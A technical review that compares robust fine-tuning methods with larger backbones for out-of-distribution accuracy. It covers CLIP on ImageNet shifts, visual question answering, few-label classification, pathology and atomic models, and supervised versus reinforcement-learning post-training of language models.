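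Switching from plain fine-tuning to TRACER on a ViT-B/16 would gain about as much (8.4 points) as keeping plain fine-tuning and switching to ViT-L/14 (8.1). TRACER does not lower ImageNet accuracy on ViT-B/16, which is 82.8% with either method. On the ResNet-50, no method beats plain fine-tuning by as much as one point.

Morelli and colleagues tested SAE-FT on the same two vision transformers and compared it with more methods.

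| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | B/16 to L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.5 | 72.0 | +12.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.1 | 65.2 | +6.1 |
| FLYP | 60.6 | 72.8 | +12.2 |
| CAR-FT | 62.5 | 71.9 | +9.4 |
| CaRot | 63.4 | 75.6 | +12.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 64.4 | 75.8 | +11.4 |
| StarFT | 64.4 | 76.2 | +11.8 |
| SAE-FT | 64.6 | 76.0 | +11.4 |
| Best method minus plain | +5.5 | +11.0 | |

The last four methods are within 1.2 points of each other on ViT-B/16 and within 0.6 on ViT-L/14. Choosing among them matters far less than choosing the backbone, but using any of them instead of plain fine-tuning matters about as much as the backbone does.

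Yuan and colleagues, who developed FRR-FT, report results for the widest range of model sizes. Four of their printed means differ by half a point from the averages of their columns, so this table uses recalculated means.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | B/32 to B/16 | B/16 to L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 43.1 | 49.8 | 59.4 | 72.0 | +9.6 | +12.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.6 | 45.4 | 54.6 | 67.4 | +9.2 | +12.8 |
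| FLYP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 56.3 | 72.8 | +9.8 | +16.5 |
| L2-SP | 42.4 | 47.5 | 62.4 | 70.5 | +14.9 | +8.1 |
| LDIFS | 41.7 | 50.1 | 60.4 | 73.1 | +10.3 | +12.7 |
| CAR-FT | 43.4 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 71.9 | +11.0 | +12.6 |
| Lipsum-FT | 41.8 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 72.7 | +9.3 | +18.1 |
| CaRot | 41.8 | 47.6 | 58.4 | 73.5 | +10.8 | +15.1 |
| FRR-FT | 46.8 | 52.2 | 63.0 | 74.2 | +10.8 | +11.2 |
| FRR-FT minus plain | +5.2 | +6.8 | +8.4 | +6.8 | | |

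Here, each move to the next vision transformer improves results more than the fine-tuning method does. FRR-FT adds 6.8 points to ViT-B/32, while switching to ViT-B/16 with plain fine-tuning adds 9.2. FRR-FT also improves the ResNet-50, which TRACER barely improved. With the recalculated zero-shot mean, CAR-FT beats the zero-shot ResNet-50 too, although Yuan and colleagues say that only their own method does.

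With L2-SP, ViT-B/16 reached only 75.5% on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for plain fine-tuning, so L2-SP is a weaker rival to FRR-FT on this model than it looks. The penalty was probably too strong for the model to learn the task properly. On ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, L2-SP was slightly better on ImageNet than plain fine-tuning, so its two gains from size partly reflect differences in how much the penalty restricted the model.

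### The ViT-L/14 baseline

The three tables are not fully independent. Every ViT-L/14 result for plain fine-tuning matches one of two rows in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced CaRot. One row has 84.7% on ImageNet and a mean of 65.2% on the four shifts, and the other has 85.3% and 67.4%.

The papers differ on which row is plain fine-tuning and which is LP-FT. Morelli and colleagues label the first row plain fine-tuning, while Yuan and colleagues give that label to the second. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues use one labelling in their detailed results and the opposite one in their summary. The labelling in their summary matches the main text of the CaRot paper. If the second row is plain fine-tuning, TRACER's gain on ViT-L/14 falls from 11.5 to 9.3 points, and the gain from a larger model under plain fine-tuning rises from 8.1 to 10.3 points.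 The best method in Morelli and colleagues' comparison would then gain 8.8 points on ViT-L/14 instead of 11.0.

The shared rows also distort the comparison by Yuan and colleagues. Their plain fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 averaged 54.6%, but the CaRot paper reports 58.7% on the same sets. Their table therefore seems to combine a weaker baseline from one laboratory at ViT-B/16 with a stronger one from another at ViT-L/14. That would overstate the gain from size and understate FRR-FT's gain on ViT-L/14. Their FLYP row on ViT-L/14 is also identical to the one in the CaRot paper, which may help explain FLYP's 16.5-point jump.

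*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* does not make this switch. Averaged over five shifts including ObjectNet, plain fine-tuning scored 42.0% on the ResNet-50, 57.5% on ViT-B/16 and 66.0% on ViT-L/14. CaRot raised these averages by 0.7, about 5 and about 8 points, respectively. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 added 8.5 points with plain fine-tuning and 11.6 with CaRot. The larger backbone still scores higher, but by less than in the table from Yuan and colleagues.

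### Which shifts benefit

Changing the fine-tuning method and enlarging the model produce gains on different test sets. The next table uses results from Asadollahzadeh and colleagues to show the two gains separately. The first step changes the method on ViT-B/16 from plain fine-tuning to TRACER, and the second keeps TRACER but moves to ViT-L/14. Taking the steps in this order avoids the disputed baseline.

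| Test set | Plain to TRACER, on ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, with TRACER |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.6 | +4.4 |
| ImageNet-R | +10.8 | +10.4 |
| ImageNet-A | +15.5 | +20.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +5.7 | +10.0 |

The fine-tuning method makes little difference on ImageNet-V2, because plain fine-tuning already improves accuracy there and a robust method has no loss to prevent. A larger backbone helps because it is generally better at recognising ordinary photographs.

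On ImageNet-R, changing the fine-tuning method helps about as much as changing the backbone. Results for the smaller models are similar. FRR-FT adds 9.1 points to ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-R and 6.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, while switching to ViT-B/16 with plain fine-tuning adds 8.9 and 6.1. A method that preserves CLIP's knowledge of drawings and paintings can therefore help as much as a better model that loses some of that knowledge.

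Changing the fine-tuning method and changing the backbone both produce their largest gains on ImageNet-A, but changing the backbone helps more. On ViT-B/32, FRR-FT adds 8.6 points, while switching to ViT-B/16 adds 15.8. Backbones will therefore seem to matter more in a study whose average gives ImageNet-A a lot of weight.

### Whether the method's gain shrinks as models grow

So far, robust methods have remained useful as models have improved. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the best method's gain over plain fine-tuning rises from 5.2 points on the ResNet-50 to 8.4 on ViT-B/16, then falls to 6.8 on ViT-L/14. The median gain of their seven methods, a better guide to what a typical method does, rises throughout across the four models, from 0.2 points to 2.2, 4.7 and 5.4. In the tables from the other two papers, the best method gains more on ViT-L/14 than on ViT-B/16, whichever of the two rows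 is taken as the plain baseline.

The older methods also improve more on plain fine-tuning when the model is larger. In the comparison by Morelli and colleagues, WiSE-FT beats plain fine-tuning by 5.3 points on ViT-B/16 and 10.6 on ViT-L/14, and FLYP beats it by 1.5 and 7.6.

This happens largely because plain fine-tuning reduces the accuracy of better models more. It leaves the ResNet-50 only about 1 point below its zero-shot accuracy on the shifted sets, but leaves ViT-L/14 between 4.6 and 6.8 points below. A method that prevents most of the loss will therefore show a larger gain on the larger model, even if it works no better there.

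The gain over the zero-shot model is slightly smaller for the larger model. TRACER beats zero-shot CLIP by 6.0 points on ViT-B/16 and 4.7 on ViT-L/14, SAE-FT by 5.1 and 4.0, and FRR-FT by 3.6 and 2.2. This is only weak evidence that the methods become less effective as models grow, because larger models make fewer errors and so have less room to improve. The results don't include models with more than about 300 million image-encoder weights, and the trend could change above that size.

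### Earlier results on size and fine-tuning

In 2021, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Big Transfer (BiT) model on ImageNet. The models were ResNets of different depths and widths, pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. Effective robustness peaked during fine-tuning and then faded, and the peak was higher for larger models. At the end of fine-tuning, the largest model kept some effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, but none on ImageNet-V2.

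Several attempts to keep the robustness from fading did not work. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 mixed with images from ImageNet, its pre-training data, to reduce forgetting. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without the added images, but the model was no more robust on the shifted CIFAR-10 test set. Reusing the pre-trained head or changing the order of easy and hard examples did not help either.

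These results suggested that a larger backbone offered extra robustness that no known method could keep at high accuracy. WiSE-FT, published the same year, was able to keep it. On ViT-L/14, Wortsman and colleagues found that it beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 8.3 points under distribution shift and was slightly better on ImageNet too. The failed experiment with mixed-in images still shows that a model can stay accurate on its old task without keeping its robustness on the new one.

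### The case for a larger backbone

Choosing a larger vision transformer is more reliable than choosing a robust fine-tuning method. In the tables above, every method did better on ViT-B/16 than on ViT-B/32 and better again on ViT-L/14, by at least 6.1 points at each step. Among the robust methods, Lipsum-FT gained nothing on ViT-B/16 in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, and L2-SP gained only 0.3 points on the same model in the tests by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues.

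Comparing the effect of the backbone with that of the best method also makes methods look more effective than they usually are. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* tests a penalty that favours models whose outputs change in a simple way between one image and another. With three seeds per model, the penalty raised mean accuracy over five shifts from 44.0% to 45.3% on ViT-B/32 and from 53.7% to 55.3% on ViT-B/16. Switching from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 raised accuracy by about 10 points, with or without the penalty. The same group trained all four models, so differences between laboratories cannot explain this result.

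The larger backbone, ViT-L/14, reaches 72.0% zero-shot accuracy on the four shifts, 6.5 points more than the best fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in any of the three tables. But its ImageNet accuracy is only 75.6%, compared with about 83% for the best fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models, so the choice also depends on how much ordinary ImageNet photographs matter to the user.

### The case for a better method

The main counterargument is that plain fine-tuning can lose the benefit of a better backbone. Morelli and colleagues also fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 version of the newer SigLIP2, which has the same basic architecture as CLIP's ViT-B/16 but much better pre-training.

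| Mean over four shifts | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | Gain from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.5 | 71.8 | +12.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.1 | 60.5 | +1.4 |
| WiSE-FT | 64.4 | 72.8 | +8.4 |
| SAE-FT | 64.6 | 73.0 | +8.4 |

Before fine-tuning, SigLIP2 leads the older backbone by 12.3 points. Its lead shrinks to 1.4 points with plain fine-tuning, but only to 8.4 with SAE-FT. On SigLIP2, SAE-FT scores 12.5 points higher than plain fine-tuning, the largest gain from a method in these comparisons. Someone who tested both backbones with only plain fine-tuning would conclude that the newer one offered little benefit.

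The evidence is limited because the plain CLIP result comes from another laboratory, and a gentler fine-tuning recipe might have preserved more of SigLIP2's robustness. Morelli and colleagues also searched for the best strength of SAE-FT and used the best α for WiSE-FT. But the two robust methods give almost the same result even though they work quite differently.

A good method can also make up for a smaller model. With ViT-B/16, SAE-FT reaches 64.6% and TRACER 65.5%, while plain fine-tuning of ViT-L/14 reaches 65.2% or 67.4%, depending on which row is correct. FRR-FT is further behind, at 63.0%. On ImageNet itself, the larger model still leads by about 2 points.

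### What "size" includes

Part of the apparent gain from model size comes from finer resolution. ViT-B/16 has more patches than ViT-B/32 but nearly the same number of weights, so the 9 to 11 points between them cannot come from extra weights. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* suggests that the finer grid of patches helps the model capture more local detail. ViT-L/14 has both more patches and more weights than ViT-B/16, and none of these papers separates the two effects. Comparing the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer is weak evidence about size because the architecture changes as well.

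Pre-training data are a smaller problem within the three tables, because all the models there come from OpenAI and were trained on the same data. They matter more when comparing models from different sources. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* reports results for a fine-tuned ViT-L/14 that was pre-trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-text pairs. It reached 87.3% on ImageNet and averaged 71.2% on the four shifts, at least 3.8 points more than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with plain fine-tuning. The fine-tuning recipe also differed, so the pre-training data may explain only part of that gap.

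### How far tuning could explain the method's gain

The new method in each of the three papers has the highest mean on ViT-B/16, but its authors probably tuned it more carefully than its rivals. Most of the gain over plain fine-tuning remains if one leaves out the new method and uses the best competing one. On ViT-B/16, CaRot is 6.9 points better than plain fine-tuning in the results of Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, and WiSE-FT and StarFT are 5.3 points better in those of Morelli and colleagues. In those of Yuan and colleagues, LDIFS is 5.8 points better if one excludes the over-restricted L2-SP model.

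FRR-FT also has the advantage of training on strongly altered copies of the images, which plain fine-tuning in that paper apparently did not use. On ViT-B/32, the loss term that encourages consistent predictions on original and altered images raised the mean from 45.4% to 48.5% without using the pre-trained model as a reference. Nearly half of FRR-FT's 6.8-point gain could therefore come from using altered images well rather than from staying close to the pre-trained model.

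TRACER's accuracy under distribution shift depends little on the strength of its distillation penalty, λ_SD. When Asadollahzadeh and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 10, mean accuracy over five shifts stayed between 61.9% and 64.1%, and the weakest setting was still 2.4 points better than FLYP, which has no teacher. Very strong distillation lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.3% to 80.5%.

SAE-FT is more sensitive to its settings. When Morelli and colleagues doubled the number of active dictionary entries from 16 to 32 without retuning the penalty, the mean over four shifts fell from 64.6% to 60.7%, only 1.6 points above plain fine-tuning. The simple squared penalty on the image features does almost as well as a tuned SAE-FT, so someone with little time for tuning could start with that penalty.

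The quality of the plain baseline matters more than any of these settings. Its mean on ViT-B/16 ranges from 54.6% to 59.1% across the three papers, and this 4.5-point difference is more than half the gain from TRACER or FRR-FT. The learning rate may be one reason, since Wortsman and colleagues found that a high rate can lower accuracy under distribution shift by several points. Yuan and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.00003, three times the rate that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues used, and had the lower baseline. Morelli and colleagues had the highest baseline, so their estimate of 5.5 points is the safest figure for what a good method adds to ViT-B/16.

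### What each choice costs

A larger backbone takes more compute every time someone uses it, while most robust fine-tuning methods add compute only during training. ViT-L/14 needs roughly 4.6 times as much compute per image as ViT-B/16.

TRACER takes 1.38 times as long to train as plain fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues needed about 70 minutes to prepare the SAE-FT dictionary for ViT-B/16, compared with about 18 hours for ten passes through ImageNet on the same GPU. Peak memory rose from 6.4 to 7.0 gigabytes, mostly to hold the frozen pre-trained model. Neither method changes how much compute the finished model needs. DaWin needs more because it uses predictions from both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model to choose a new weight average for each image.

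Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for ten passes through ImageNet and then uses it to classify 100 million images. Training on an image takes about three times as much compute as classifying one. The totals below are in units of the compute ViT-B/16 uses to classify one image.

| Choice | Training | Use | Total (millions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, plain fine-tuning | 38 | 100 | 138 |
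| ViT-B/16, TRACER | 53 | 100 | 153 |
| ViT-L/14, plain fine-tuning | 177 | 460 | 637 |
| ViT-L/14, TRACER | 244 | 460 | 704 |

TRACER on ViT-B/16 costs about a quarter as much as plain fine-tuning of ViT-L/14, and its OOD accuracy is either about the same or about 2 points lower. If the company can afford ViT-L/14, adding TRACER to it raises the total cost by about 11% and OOD accuracy by 9 to 11.5 points. This assumes that TRACER slows training by the same factor on both models.

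Tuning requires extra training. Trying five strengths of TRACER on ViT-B/16 would take about 265 million units, more than one plain run of ViT-L/14. But the company only has to run that search once, and the smaller model's advantage grows with every image it classifies.

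## What comparisons on other tasks found

On ImageNet, plain fine-tuning makes CLIP worse at recognising drawings and unusual photographs, and robust methods mostly prevent that loss. On many other tasks the pre-trained model starts out weak, so it has little robustness to lose. Some methods that do well on ImageNet don't help on these tasks, and weight interpolation can do considerable harm.

### Visual question answering

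Huang and colleagues built FRAMES-VQA to compare fine-tuning methods on models that write short answers to questions about pictures. Their main backbone was PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with about three billion weights. They fine-tuned it on VQAv2, which has 443,752 training questions about photographs, and tested it on nine other sets. Six are near shifts, most of which change VQAv2 in one respect, such as by erasing an object or rephrasing the question. The other three are far shifts, with pictures and questions from other sources. TextVQA requires reading text in the picture, VizWiz has users' own photographs, and OK-VQA requires outside knowledge.

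All methods used LoRA with rank 8 in the attention layers. Huang and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on VQAv2's validation questions. An answer earns full marks if at least three of ten people gave it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| PaliGemma-3B with LoRA | VQAv2 (ID) | Six near shifts | Three far shifts | All nine shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
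| Linear probing | 78.2 | 67.4 | 30.2 | 55.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 | 62.6 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 | 53.5 |
| FTP | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 | 63.6 |

Plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on all nine shifted sets, and only SPD had a higher overall mean. SPD led by 0.9 points, but with only one result per method, random variation in training could explain the gap. FTP was 4.2 points better than plain fine-tuning on the far shifts but 4.5 points worse on VQAv2, even at κ = 0, its weakest setting. Most of the gain on the far shifts came from TextVQA, where FTP led by 7.0 points.

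Some of the near-shift sets were hardly more difficult for these models than VQAv2. Every method scored higher on IV-VQA, the set with irrelevant objects erased, than on VQAv2. On VQA-CP, which changes how often each answer occurs, every method came within half a point of its VQAv2 score. A third near set, VQA-CE, consists of VQAv2 validation questions, so the data used to choose settings overlapped with the test data. The overall mean gives the near sets twice the weight of the far ones. With equal weights, FTP would be 0.7 points ahead of plain fine-tuning instead of 0.5 behind.

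#### Why weight interpolation did harm

WiSE-FT did worse than plain fine-tuning on every test set. According to Huang and colleagues, it relies on fine-tuning having reduced robustness and on the loss staying low along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. They argue that neither condition held here.

The table supports the first point more clearly than the second. The interpolated model averaged 53.5% over the nine shifts, while choosing at random between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models for each question would average 49.9%, so the path between the models was good enough for interpolation to beat that simple mixture. The problem was the zero-shot model, which was 25 points worse than the fine-tuned one. Choosing α by ID validation accuracy, with α = 1 among the options, would have given a model at least as good on VQAv2 as the plain fine-tuned one.

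Huang and colleagues also suggest that plain fine-tuning did no damage because PaliGemma, unlike CLIP fine-tuned as a classifier, keeps its structure and pre-training loss. FLYP is based on the same idea, but the experiment does not isolate its effect, because the task and architecture also changed.

#### Other backbones and full fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues also trained all of PaliGemma's weights, and fine-tuned the larger LLaVA-7B with LoRA, using a tenth of the VQAv2 data in both cases. The table gives the mean over the nine shifts.

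| Method | PaliGemma, LoRA, all data | PaliGemma, all weights, 10% of data | LLaVA-7B, LoRA, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 37.2 | 37.2 | 2.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.6 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| LP-FT | 59.3 | 45.1 | 21.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 53.5 | – | 32.0 |
| FTP | 62.2 | 53.7 | 47.7 |
| SPD | 63.6 | 53.4 | 51.3 |

In all three settings, SPD scored higher than plain fine-tuning and LP-FT scored lower. FTP and SPD gained more than 4 points over plain fine-tuning when all weights could change, perhaps because LoRA already restricts the model, so a penalty helps less. The full fine-tuning test also used only a tenth of the training data, which could also explain the difference. The ID scores in that test are suspicious. Plain fine-tuning reached 95.8% on VQAv2, compared with 86.3% for LoRA with all the data, yet its accuracy on the near shifts was 14 points lower than LoRA's. Validation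 questions may have leaked into training.

Results from image classification may carry over poorly to this task because much of the shift is in the questions. Among the test items farthest from the training data in the model's combined features, 46% paired an unfamiliar question with a familiar kind of picture, and only 10% paired a familiar question with an unfamiliar kind of picture.

### Classification with few labels

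In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues tested whether robust methods still help with few labelled images. They combined LP-FT, WiSE-FT and model soups with several ViT-B/16 backbones, including CLIP as well as MSN and DINO, which learned from ImageNet's images without their labels. The tasks were ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon, the WILDS task of finding tumours in tissue from new hospitals. The small training sets ranged from about 1,000 to 30,000 images.

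On ImageNet with CLIP, whether fine-tuning was worthwhile depended on the number of labels. The table shows the change in mean OOD accuracy relative to zero-shot CLIP, in percentage points. The last row uses results from the two methods' original papers.

| ImageNet images per class | LP-FT | Model soup | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −34.2 | −33.6 | +0.5 |
| 5 | −17.6 | −15.4 | +0.8 |
| About 13 | −12.7 | −9.9 | +1.0 |
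| All | +3.0 | – | +5.6 |

LP-FT replaces CLIP's text-based head with one learned from the labels, and one image per class is too few to learn it well. WiSE-FT starts from the text-based head and stays close to the zero-shot model. With few labels, WiSE-FT does far better than LP-FT but barely better than zero-shot CLIP.

The effect of interpolation is easier to isolate with the self-supervised backbones. For these, Singh and colleagues averaged the linear-probing and LP-FT models, so the averaged model can be compared directly with LP-FT.

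| Training data | ImageNet, MSN | ImageNet, DINO | iWildCam, MSN | iWildCam, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set | +2.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Middle set | +2.9 | +1.0 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Largest small set | +2.7 | +1.2 | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| Full dataset | −0.3 | −18.6 | −5.7 | −4.7 |

Averaging helped on ImageNet when there were few labels, but usually hurt on iWildCam. On Camelyon it did no noticeable harm, and with the full dataset it added 5.2 points for MSN and 1.6 for DINO. The 18.6-point loss looks like a failure of linear mode connectivity. Based on the paper's reference line, averaging cut DINO's ImageNet accuracy from about 81% to 56%. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet had probably moved the weights too far from the linear-probing model.

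Singh and colleagues conclude that only WiSE-FT with CLIP improved robustness on all three datasets at every training size. One of their tables contradicts this for the smallest Camelyon set, but two others support it, so the first table's rows are probably out of order. On Camelyon, however, they chose the α with the best ID validation accuracy, which was α = 1, meaning no interpolation. At α = 0.5, OOD accuracy on the full dataset was 70.6%, compared with 94.3% at α = 1, because zero-shot CLIP was barely better than chance at 51.6%.

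No method won every comparison. WiSE-FT beat LP-FT on iWildCam by 3 to 11 points with CLIP, even though zero-shot CLIP was weak there. However, the two methods also started from different heads. RobustViT, which trains a model to focus on the outline of the object, improved MSN on ImageNet by 1.1 to 5.7 points across all four training sizes. It suits pictures of a single object, and Singh and colleagues could not readily apply it to tissue slides.

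The best backbone varied too. DINO did better than CLIP on iWildCam and Camelyon when both were used with frozen features and few labels. DINO's ViT-S/16 also beat its ViT-B/16 on Camelyon, although the ViT-B/16 has about four times as many weights.

*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* uses zero-shot CLIP accuracy as a rough measure of how close a task is to CLIP's pre-training. Of its tasks, DomainNet was the closest and iWildCam the most distant. Zero-shot accuracy is a useful first check before interpolating, but it isn't enough on its own to predict whether interpolation will help, since WiSE-FT did well on iWildCam.

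### Seven ways to fine-tune one transformer

Li and colleagues found that most of the seven fine-tuning methods they compared on DomainNet were about equally robust. They fine-tuned their supervised ViT-Base on one of DomainNet's six styles and tested it on the others. The methods included full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA, and BitFit, which changes only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs.

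Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy, at 73% with a spread of 2 points across training styles. Linear probing had the lowest, at 61% with a spread of 5 points, and the other methods were close to full fine-tuning. During training, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then levelled off. By contrast, robustness to adversarial attacks on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, rose to about 25% early in training and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy stayed high.

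The DomainNet figures are the highest scores reached during training, which amounts to oracle selection. They would hide the drop if a method reached a good score early and then lost it. None of the seven methods penalises distance from the pre-trained model or averages weights, so the study provides little evidence about those families. The backbone also had no zero-shot classifier whose accuracy fine-tuning could reduce.

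Models trained on photographs had lower OOD accuracy (64%) than models trained on infographics (73%) or quick doodles (72%). Each model's OOD test excludes the style it was trained on, so the photograph models weren't tested on what is probably the easiest style, and the doodle models weren't tested on what is probably the hardest. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that doodles are better training data.

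### Attacks and artificial damage

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* varies the backbone and the fine-tuning method on a much larger scale, but it tests only synthetic and adversarial perturbations. Its 40 backbones have 5 million to 90 million weights, and its six datasets are small and cover subjects such as aircraft, flowers and land use.

One of its two losses, classic adversarial training, minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image x′. The other, TRADES, minimises

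CE(f(x), y) + β KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)),

where CE is cross-entropy, x is the original image and y its label. The first term rewards accuracy on ordinary images, and the second rewards giving the same predictions after an attack. The three protocols were full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs and linear probing for 50 epochs. The researchers tuned each combination separately and tested it on clean images, three kinds of attack and common damage such as blur and noise.

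Under the longest protocol, the odds of TRADES beating classic adversarial training rose steeply with model size, and TRADES produced the three best large models. Convolutional and hybrid networks benefited most from TRADES, while attention-based networks, which include vision transformers, did about equally well with either loss. The study reports these interactions mainly as ranks, so their effect on accuracy is less clear. The published totals for one small network, EdgeNeXt, work out to an average accuracy of 48.9% with TRADES and 42.9% with classic adversarial training across all datasets and perturbations.

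The protocol mattered even more than the loss. The best mean accuracy was 66% with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, about 41% with 5 epochs, and 43% with linear probing. Backbones with adversarial pre-training took the top three places under the latter two protocols, but none ranked higher than ninth with 50 epochs.

### Tissue slides and atomic structures

In medical imaging, robustness can come from fine-tuning. Models pre-trained on tissue slides often learn to recognize which hospital prepared a slide, because hospitals use different stains and scanners. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved the overall rank of every model tested. Eight of the ten most robust models on PathoROB, a benchmark for this problem, were fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, one model's features grouped slides by hospital and hardly at all by the presence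 of cancer, and fine-tuning reversed this.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found gains for every backbone on PathoROB and a second benchmark, using three seeds. Calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) got worse for several models. Both papers apply a fine-tuning method to many backbones, which is good evidence that the method's benefit does not depend on one model. Neither shows whether another method would do better.

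*Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) compares plain fine-tuning, LoRA and a third method on two families of pre-trained models, MP0 and OMat, which predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. It tests them on materials used in lithium batteries. On both OOD test sets, the OMat model without fine-tuning had errors comparable to those of the best fine-tuned MP0 models, so switching to the better pre-trained model helped about as much as fine-tuning MP0. Similarly, zero-shot ViT-L/14 beats fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's shifts.

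### Language models

#### Plain fine-tuning against robust methods

Plain fine-tuning is also hard to beat in language tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different group from the developers of FRR-FT, built a benchmark called BOSS for *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. It has five tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering, each with one dataset for fine-tuning and three for OOD testing. The researchers used T5-large for four tasks and DeBERTa-large for the fifth. Both are older language models with fewer than a billion weights.

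Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that five established robustness methods gave no significant improvement over plain fine-tuning, though some helped slightly in particular cases. This is more striking because they favoured test sets on which a plainly fine-tuned model did badly, which should have put plain fine-tuning at a disadvantage. For example, they left out IMDb film reviews because T5-large, trained on Amazon reviews, scored 92.7% on them, compared with 90.9% on other Amazon reviews. They kept a set of tweets on which it scored 49.9%.

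In BOSS, OOD accuracy usually rose with ID accuracy. One exception was in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On ANLI, a test written to fool models, accuracy first fell as ID accuracy rose and then recovered. The ranking of two methods on such a test could depend on how long each one trained.

*SAFT* (2024) reports a better result on the same benchmark for a newer method that updates only a small share of the weights. The method consistently beat plain fine-tuning out of distribution (OOD) and beat LoRA on four of the five tasks. The paper presents the best OOD performance and tests several sparsity levels, so part of the lead may come from choosing the level by its OOD score.

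#### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Recent work on language models mostly compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains a model to reproduce given answers, much as plain fine-tuning does. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. RL often does better on unfamiliar data. In a summary of earlier studies, *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) cites an 8-point gain in OOD accuracy for RL over SFT on medical multiple-choice questions.

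In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much each method makes a model forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings per method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated older ones. At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained with RL kept much more of their old ability. This comparison measures retention of other tasks, not accuracy on a shifted version of the same task.

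Forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small experiment with handwritten digits. The digit task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose the original network gives a picture of an even digit a probability of 0.3 of being "4" and 0.1 of being "8", with the rest on odd digits. Training labels split 3 to 1 between "4" and "8" change its outputs least, while labelling every such picture "0" changes them much more.

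RL tends to find the nearer solution because it learns from answers the model already gives. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network by SFT on the nearest correct labels, it forgot even less than with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers used in training, not from its loss.

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for OOD accuracy, tested on the number puzzle Countdown with larger numbers than in training. SFT matched the accuracy of the expert that supplied the answers when the model was capable of imitating that expert, but did much worse when the model was not.

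Two other papers qualify these results. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tests the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model and also finds that RL forgets less. However, it finds that RL learns the new task more slowly and that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons differed in training length and in whether the SFT answers included long written reasoning. A fair comparison of SFT with RL has to control for the training answers as carefully as a comparison of image methods controls for augmentation.

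### Which findings recur

The table compares the main findings across tasks, including those on ImageNet.

| Finding | Where it recurs | Where it fails or reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning lowers OOD accuracy | CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A | Visual question answering; CLIP on Camelyon and camera traps |
| Averaging with the pre-trained weights helps | CLIP on ImageNet, with many labels or few | Visual question answering; CLIP on Camelyon; MSN and DINO on most iWildCam training sets |
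| LP-FT beats plain fine-tuning | CLIP on ImageNet, in most comparisons | All three visual question answering tests |
| Limiting the distance between weights helps | SPD in all three visual question answering tests; FTP on far shifts with PaliGemma | FTP on VQAv2 itself, and with LLaVA-7B |
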